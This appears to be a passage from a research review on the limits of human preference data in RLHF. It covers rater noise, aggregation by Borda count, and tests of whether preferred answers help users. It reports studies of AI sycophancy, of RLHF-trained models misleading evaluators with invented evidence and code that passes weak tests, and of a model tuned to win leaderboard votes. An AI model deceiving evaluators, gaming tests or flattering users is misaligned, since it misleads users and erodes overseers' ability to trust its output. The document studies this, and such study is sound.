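| Type | Where the response comes from | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but must answer | Large swings when the same item comes up again |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a view from whatever stands out | Changes when the wording changes |
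| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the item or the task | Illogical scores, such as praise for an answer that only repeats the question |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though it may not be fully formed | Usually none: scores stay stable over time and across wordings |

These checks measure consistency, so they don't detect raters who consistently judge the wrong thing. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check and still disagree.

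The researchers applied the checks to two datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people judged how harmful each of 150 requests was, including many chosen because they were borderline. Both datasets contain ratings on scales of about 100 points, so they can't show how often raters reverse a pairwise choice. A rater who gives scores 30 points higher on one day than on another may still prefer the same answer on both days.

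In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These shares do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also labelled cases non-attitudes partly because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about them, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistently scored greeting received that label.

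PluriHarms compared ratings for three pairs of requests that one researcher had judged equivalent apart from the wording. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The rate was 5% for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater gave the reactor requests 100 and 0. But raters as a group scored one reactor request 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

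The abstract reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers split raters at the median and simulated verdicts by groups of five. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two changes. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

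The researchers also use "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from random groups of that rater's ratings. A rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe privacy requests could get a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Still, raters with high ratios tended to judge requests as less harmful (correlation of −0.65), so filtering them out would make the data stricter as well as less noisy. The researchers could not predict the ratio from demographic or psychological traits, so it is hard to screen for such raters in advance.

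### Defending a choice they did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of those choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had chosen and asked for a reason. Participants pointed out 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

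In one case, a participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised that answer's "specific and accurate information".

Missing a swap does not prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants saw only one answer on the second page, so they may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten which text they chose. In 34.5% of the trials, the reason they gave fitted the answer they had originally chosen, and in 21% it fitted the swapped one. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed it was a technical fault. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their choices were arbitrary.

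The swaps also came after participants had chosen. In ordinary rating work, the platform records the original choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. It is better evidence against relying on raters' written explanations, since people can explain a choice they never made. AI judges had a different weakness. Among thirteen older models, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time when Wu said the other answer was much better and urged it to reconsider.

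In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 4.5 points. But reversing about 16% of the labels was enough to halve the smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's. This roughly matches the Bradley–Terry formula, under which random reversals shrink the gaps but leave the better answer ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so a developer who tracks nothing else may not notice how much the gaps have shrunk.

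At 50%, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, yet the smaller model's scores still rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.39). Models may therefore favor longer answers when raters have no preference to report. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Reversing close pairs is a harsher test than real indecision, because undecided raters would get about half of them right by chance.

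### A preference that depends on the day

Raters may have a definite preference that changes with their mood or fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk formalise this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average chance rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the score gap grows by 0.12. With the weak KL penalty from the earlier examples (β = 0.1), training would turn an even mix of answers into one with 77% of the favoured kind.

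Hiring more raters may also add less precision than expected. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments within each group correlate at 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. All of these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation in preference work. The proposed audit would check whether judgments drift during a session or after exposure to distressing material. It would also check whether trained models favour quick emotional validation mainly when users are in distress. Judgments that stayed stable over time would weaken the hypothesis.

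In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) did measure how pairwise judgments change from day to day, though on a different subject. They asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, dependent children and past crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled.

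On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly split. The 20% figure is more serious than it looks, because the measure counts departures from each person's majority answer, and even someone who answered by tossing a coin six times would score only about 34% on average.

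These reversals do not settle the dispute between economists and psychologists, because a fixed preference plus random noise would also produce more reversals on close pairs. The stronger evidence of changing preferences comes from models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each person's choices in each session. Each person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second.

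### Where judgments are likely to hold

The usual reply to these doubts is that raters can recognise a bad answer without a settled philosophy. Ghafouri and colleagues concede this, and the lopsided kidney cases support it. Agreement between raters follows a similar pattern. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two trained people scored each answer in a Korean dataset from 1 to 5, and they agreed most often on the lowest score and least often on the highest. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed on 86% of comparisons about harmlessness but only 70% about helpfulness.

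The table applies this evidence to common rating tasks. Some placements are inferences, since few of these tasks have had a repeat test with pairs of AI answers.

| Probably a stable judgment | More likely to depend on the question or the day |
|---|---|
| Code that runs or code that crashes | Two working scripts with different styles of comments |
| A correct fact or an error the rater can check | Two accurate explanations with different levels of detail |
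| An answer or a repetition of the question | Two friendly replies to "Hello" |
| Help with a harmless request or with a plainly dangerous one | Help or refusal when a request could serve security research or an attack |
| Advice that addresses a crisis or advice that ignores it | Comfort first or practical steps first |

As assistants improve, more comparisons are likely to fall in the right-hand column, because both answers will be correct and the rater will have to choose between them by style, tone or emphasis.

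A stable judgment can still be wrong if the rater lacks the expertise to spot an error, and a rater's indifference does not make two answers equally good for the user. The rater may have no view on how two working scripts are organised, but six months later one may take a programmer an hour to change and the other a day.

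## Can comparisons show how much users care?

Pooling users' judgments could produce the wrong ranking even if users judged the answers themselves, sincerely and consistently over time. A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. A user who slightly prefers one greeting to another contributes one label, and so does a user whose preferred answer prevents a dangerous drug interaction.

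Willingness to pay is measured in money, so researchers can add it up across users. If one user would pay $1 to get answer A instead of B, and another would pay $20 to get B, the total favours B. But willingness to pay also rises with income. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company asking customers whether its college admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 richer students would each pay $2 to skip this information and 20 poorer ones would each pay $5 to see it. A vote would favour leaving it out, and so would the dollar totals ($160 to $100), although the grant may determine whether the poorer students can afford college.

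### Sixty users against forty

Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 more than answer B to 60% of users, and B is worth 3 more than A to the other 40%. A's average advantage over B is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.9, so B is better on average. The table shows what happens when users compare the two answers with ordinary logistic noise (scale parameter λ = 1) and when they compare them ten times more precisely (λ = 10).

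| | Gain from A over B | Chance of choosing A (λ = 1) | Chance of choosing A (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| 40% of users | −3 | 5% | 0% |
| Everyone | −0.9 on average | 39% | 60% |

A reward model would correctly rank B above A, by 0.44, with ordinary noise, but would score A 0.39 higher with precise comparisons. The order reverses when λ is a little above 3.

How much people care affects the reward model only through how inconsistently they choose. Everyone's interests are the same in both columns. At λ = 1, the majority cares so little that it picks B 38% of the time, so the minority's consistent choices decide the result. At λ = 10, nearly everyone picks their favourite every time, and A wins 60% of comparisons whether the minority stands to lose 3 or 300.

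Even when users' choices are noisy, comparisons reveal very little about how much they care. With ordinary noise, raising the minority's stake from 3 to 30 lowers A's share only from 39% to 37%, because people with a stake of 3 already choose B 95% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose some larger amount. The majority choose the option 73% of the time, which alone gives it 0.7 × 73% = 51% of all comparisons, so it wins however much the others lose. The paper also shows, in a simplified setting, that standard training averages users' tastes but gives the most weight to the least decided users.

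Inconsistency is also an ambiguous sign of how much a user cares. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that a user who cares little can be just as inconsistent as one who cares a lot but finds the answers hard to judge.

Quality control can remove whatever information the ratings contain about strength of preference. Suppose three raters slightly prefer A (1 point each) and two strongly prefer B (3 points each). The average favours B by 0.6 points. But if a developer keeps only the three judgments that agree most, as Wang and colleagues did, the dataset will record a slight preference for A.

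### Hidden context and Borda counting

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how standard training combines mixed judgments in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgment but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the person's income. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly paired answers, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer from the pool.

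Hidden context can come from a developer's instructions. In Anthropic's public preference data, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which criterion a rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on the mixture. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points.

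Borda count can favor an option that the majority doesn't prefer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two. Borda count instead adds up how many times each color is ranked above another, and red leads blue by seven to six because nobody ranks red last. Red may be the better result if the two people who put blue last strongly dislike it, but the rankings don't show whether they do.

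Borda count can also depart from average value, often by favouring compromise options. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups who want different summaries. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, yet medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against either. If people compared ten times more precisely, that narrow majority would rise to 67%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates this to an old criticism of Borda count, that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that divide people.

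The ranking also depends on the rest of the pool. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups valued the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated the Borda counts. Changing only how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 9%. These calculations used survey answers rather than comparisons of AI output, but developers make a similar choice when they decide which models write the answers that raters see.

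None of this happens if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, because Borda count and average value then give the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without such an assumption, no method can always recover average value from anonymous comparisons. If answer A wins 60% of the time, everyone may be wavering between the two answers, or 60% of people may always choose A. Two judgments from the same person help distinguish these cases. In a small simulation, Shirali and colleagues used such pairs to bring the trained model closer to the average.

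### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the possible loss. They define a training method's distortion as

best achievable average value ÷ average value the trained assistant delivers

for the population of users where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the value they could have had. Each user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry choices with scale parameter λ. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

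(λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It doesn't use scores and treats training as a game between two players who each submit a mix of answers. It looks for a mix that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the assistant could produce.

| λ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Worst case for standard training is at most |
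|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large λ, the worst case for standard training is at least about λ, twice that of Nash learning. The last column also assumes that training can move the assistant any distance from its starting model. If developers limit that distance, the worst case for standard training can grow exponentially with λ, and for some ways of pairing answers it has no limit. Nash learning keeps the same bound in all these cases.

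The shape of the logistic curve explains the part of the loss that no method can avoid. The curve is almost straight for small differences in value, so win rates follow average value. It flattens for large differences, so caring more hardly changes a person's choices. Suppose λ = 5 and 20% of users get a value of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while 80% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08. Yet every answer wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons, so the data don't show which one is special.

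Standard training can lose more because it gives each answer a single score, which depends mainly on the most common comparisons. If A and B were mostly compared with a third answer, C, their scores reflect how each did against C. When the starting model almost never produces C, the limit on drift leaves the assistant choosing between A and B, and their scores are a poor guide to which is better.

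Nash learning can't make up for missing information. With only two answers and no limit on drift, it follows the majority of comparisons, so it would also choose A in the sixty–forty example when users compare precisely.

Typical losses are probably much smaller than these worst cases. When Aouad and colleagues simulated users with AI models based on real people, standard reward learning disagreed with the population's average value on 12% of pairs. Their method, which fits only the direction of each choice, reduced this to 8%. They proved the method recovers the right order if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In the sixty–forty example, those differences are lopsided because many people gain a little and fewer lose a lot.

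### Asking how much better

Many raters already state how much better the preferred answer is, but not all developers use this information. Meta collected four levels of preference strength for *Llama 2* (2023) and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between two answers' scores when raters saw a bigger difference. This improved accuracy on clearly different pairs. Meta later dropped the adjustment because the gains shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gave strong preferences more weight in training rather than a wider gap, and its reward model scored 92.7 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for the regular method. Lambert writes that most developers still reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

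*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared several signs of how strongly raters prefer an answer. Raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised a reward model's score on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help. Agreement among four raters raised the score by 3.0 points, but agreement is a poor measure of how much users have at stake. In the sixty–forty example, it would indicate a weak preference even though 40% of users have a lot to lose. The benchmark also measures only whether the reward model picks the answer labelled as better, so a higher score does not show that users would be better off on average.

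Verbal labels have no common unit either. One rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the usual even spacing between levels is only a convention. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) therefore asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 amounts, and the extra question made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer.

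In one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, raters judged two assistants that differed on only three questions, then said which assistant they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred assistant in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. This is good evidence that amounts help with trade-offs between questions, such as whether to correct a medical error in one answer or polish the style of two others. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs between people, because Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's spread. This removes the effect of income differences, but also any real difference in how much raters care.

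Because no money changed hands, asking raters for amounts also brings back the overstatement that cancels out in a comparison. If raters overstate large amounts more than small ones, as people did in many of the cash experiments, the most serious cases will get too much weight.

### Different answers for different users

An assistant that gave A to the sixty and B to the forty would suit everyone without anyone having to measure how much either group cared. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a version of Nash learning that adapts to groups the assistant can recognise. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one noise-free comparison per person. With one policy for the whole population, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Adapting to six overlapping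 groups, including some based on age and coffee expertise, reduced it to 1.08. Serving the coffees at random, which requires no training, gave 1.12 and so was better for the worst-served group than the shared policy.

This works only if the groups predict what people want. An admissions chatbot would need to know a student's family income, or something closely related, to decide who should hear about the Pell Grant. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

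Knowing how a single user ranks outcomes is not always enough either. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. To choose well, a system needs to know how bad the catastrophe would be for that person, not just that it ranks last.

### Comparing one person's stakes with another's

The sixty–forty example assumes that a gain of 3 for one person is larger than a gain of 0.5 for another. Many economists reject such comparisons, because a person's choices would look the same if all their values and noise were ten times larger. On this view, the example has no right answer and distortion measures nothing real. Gölz and colleagues assume that values are comparable when they put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1.

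This objection is serious for precise totals but weak in extreme cases. Few people would doubt that missing out on college is worse than having to skip a paragraph about grants. The objection also does not justify standard training, because a ranking that changes with the mix of answers in the pool is a problem even for someone who refuses to compare people's stakes.

A developer that offers everyone the same assistant has to weigh users against each other, and counting every comparison equally is one way of doing so. Aouad and colleagues defend averaging with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that under certain conditions on rational choice, the value to a group is a sum of the values to its members. The theorem does not determine how much weight each person should get. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker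 might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People can also gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, so the forty who want B could rate it "much better" every time. Plain comparisons limit how far one person can push the result, but they do not remove the incentive to misreport. Under Borda count, a user can help a favourite answer by always voting against its closest rival.

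## Do the answers people prefer serve them better?

Survey research suggests where raters' judgments might fail, but finding out whether they do takes a direct test. Such a test measures both how much people approve of a set of answers and how much those same answers help them. Approval can be measured by votes or ratings, and help by whether people reach correct conclusions or finish tasks faster.

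When people approve of an answer that doesn't help them, there are three likely explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Why the judgment fails | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot check the answer | A fluent argument misquotes a long document | More time, expertise or tools |
| The judge is pleased by it | Advice takes the user's side in a quarrel | A judge with no part in the quarrel |
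| The judge decides too early | Code looks right but breaks the next day | Asking again after the code has run |

One study often can't tell these apart, because a busy person who reads a flattering answer may have all three problems at once.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters in Anthropic's public preference data favored answers that agreed with the user. They had a language model compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then estimated how strongly each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters were also more likely to prefer the more truthful answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage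 points.

Training can amplify even a small advantage like this. If agreeing with the user raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, training with the weak KL penalty from the earlier examples (β = 0.1) would raise the share of answers that agree from 50% to 92%.

The weights can't show how often agreement harmed users, since many users were presumably right. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for comments. Five crowd workers then chose between an answer that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

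These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so an answer that agreed with the misconceptions did not flatter them. They also had no internet access, so the best explanation of their errors is that they could not check the answers.

The preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgments, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The apparent preference for flattery may therefore be partly a preference for fuller answers.

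Two papers from November 2026 suggest that human preferences are less to blame for sycophancy than they seemed in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecks Anthropic's data and two other datasets, this time accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This fits the narrower claim that some kinds of comparison reward unwarranted agreement while many do not.

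*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three families of open models through their training and measures sycophancy at each stage. Most of it was already there after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences often added little or nothing. For two of the three families, the preference datasets were on average about as sycophantic as the example answers. But there were far more example answers, and the four most sycophantic datasets all consisted of example answers.

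Sharma and colleagues had seen a hint of this in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. The finding does not fully rule out human judgments as a cause of sycophancy, because example answers may come from assistants that other developers had trained on preferences. It also covers only models with published training recipes, which excludes the leading commercial assistants.

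### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win approval and then tested whether people could still spot the models' mistakes. In a reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, were given a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

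The researchers knew which answers were correct in both tasks. The answer key for the reading questions came from people who had worked without a time limit, and each program had a full set of tests. The table compares the models before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
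| Reading, votes from a public website | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

A lack of incentive does not explain this, because evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also tried as hard with the trained model as with the original, using the full three minutes in the reading task and spending slightly more time on the trained model's programs. Paying evaluators for accuracy might prevent carelessness, but it did not enable them to see errors that training had made harder to spot.

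The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory and included more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so the student evaluators relied on running a few tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt.

Of these studies, this one best isolates the effect of people's inability to check answers, because the evaluators had no opinion to defend and had all the information they needed. Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem was mainly the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

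The programming result needs more care because its reward did not come from people. The researchers had seen that students tended to write a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with a student's verdicts almost as strongly as another student's verdicts did (0.59 and 0.63). The result also shows a limit of the checkable rewards that developers now favour in coding, since a model can exploit a weak set of tests much as it exploits a hurried person.

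Both models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their answers will be harder for people to check. The evaluators also had a three-minute limit. A lawyer who spends a day on a document may catch what they missed, though many users spend less than three minutes on an answer.

### Votes for style

The public votes in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise how their models rank there. Voters bring their own questions, as users do, but Wen and colleagues point out that many are anonymous and untrained and spend perhaps a minute on each judgment.

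In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), called it "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. LMArena later said, in a statement Willison also reproduced, that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also tightened its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests.

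LMArena also publishes a ranking with "style control", which tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. The version Meta released came 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The drop to fifth is the better guide to the effect of style, because the model in 32nd place is a different one, and the quality of its content may also differ.

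One way to correct for style is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for features such as length or headings, like the b·φ term for a rater's taste. If two models are otherwise equal and the one that uses headings wins more often, the added term accounts for its whole advantage, and both models get the same score.

But headings may help people find what they need. Neither the votes nor the correction shows whether formatting was useful or just decorative, because the site does not record what happened when voters used the answers. The Llama 4 case is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weaker evidence that the winning answers served voters worse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that design choices and concessions to large providers also made the ranking less reliable.

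### Taking sides in a quarrel

Pleasure should distort people's judgments of an answer most when the answer is about them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers. They then read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that either affirmed or challenged them.

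Participants then rated the quality of the response and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the effect of an affirming response, measured on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
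| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the responses that left them less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones.

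The effect on willingness to repair was almost three times as large in the first experiment as in the third. This suggests caution about studies in which people imagine being the user. Someone with a real conflict has memories that one conversation may not displace, while a participant imagining a conflict has little to go on except the reply. The effect on rated quality fell much less between the two experiments.

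The affirming model in the third experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 such models posts in which the forum's readers had found the writer at fault, the models affirmed the writer 51% of the time. The 11 included GPT-4o, the model behind a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery.

Whether willingness to repair a relationship counts as a benefit depends on who was in the wrong. Readers had already judged the imagined conflicts, so apologising was arguably right in those cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that they deliberately asked participants for real conflicts that were ambiguous and fairly minor. Nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions just after the conversation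 and did not track whether the relationships recovered.

The comparison isolates the effect of taking the user's side. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like, or telling people that a human had written it, did not change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The most natural explanation for the higher ratings is that the replies pleased people, but participants may also have misjudged what they were reading, since they often called the affirming models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Failing to check whether support is impartial is a different problem from enjoying it. Asking outsiders to rate the same conversations would help separate the two.

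The experiments also lacked a neutral response because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare affirmation with disapproval, and some participants may have rated the disapproving model lower for being harsh rather than for being candid.

### Code that programmers accept

Programming offers a more concrete measure of benefit, because researchers can time the work and test the result. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Each programmer had a chat assistant, an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed, or no AI help. The researchers counted how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and compared this with how fast they worked.

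| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies with code copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% |

Programmers accepted code from GPT-3.5 the most and also worked fastest with it. But of the two CodeLlama models, they used less code from the larger one and rated it less helpful, even though it saved them more time.

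This disagreement is weaker than it looks, because with about 25 to 35 people in each group, the gaps in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with working without AI, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished. The study shows that approval can be an unreliable guide to a programmer's speed, but it compares too few models to estimate how unreliable.

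Participants' comments suggest they disliked the larger model because its suggestions often ignored the surrounding code and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the others. Irritation, like flattery, can change how much people approve of a model without much changing how well it serves them.

Some of the mismatch also comes from judging too early. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it laid out, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still in place after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama was kept more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, so retention matched the time savings more closely than acceptance did. However, the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of timing, because keeping code is also a different act from accepting it.

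### Feeling faster

Waiting does not always help. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

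Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers could test whether a program worked, but they had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could not check their estimates of the time saved. Judging too early does not explain their error, because they made the second estimate after finishing the work. Lower standards probably do not explain it either, because other developers usually reviewed the code before it went into the project. Expertise did not remove the difficulty, since machine learning experts who forecast the result also expected a time saving of 38%.

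The optimism had some basis. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Becker and colleagues cite the result as a 56% speedup. That task was small and self-contained, whereas METR's developers were changing large projects they knew in more detail than the AI did. A person's impression of an assistant may be right for one kind of work and wrong for another.

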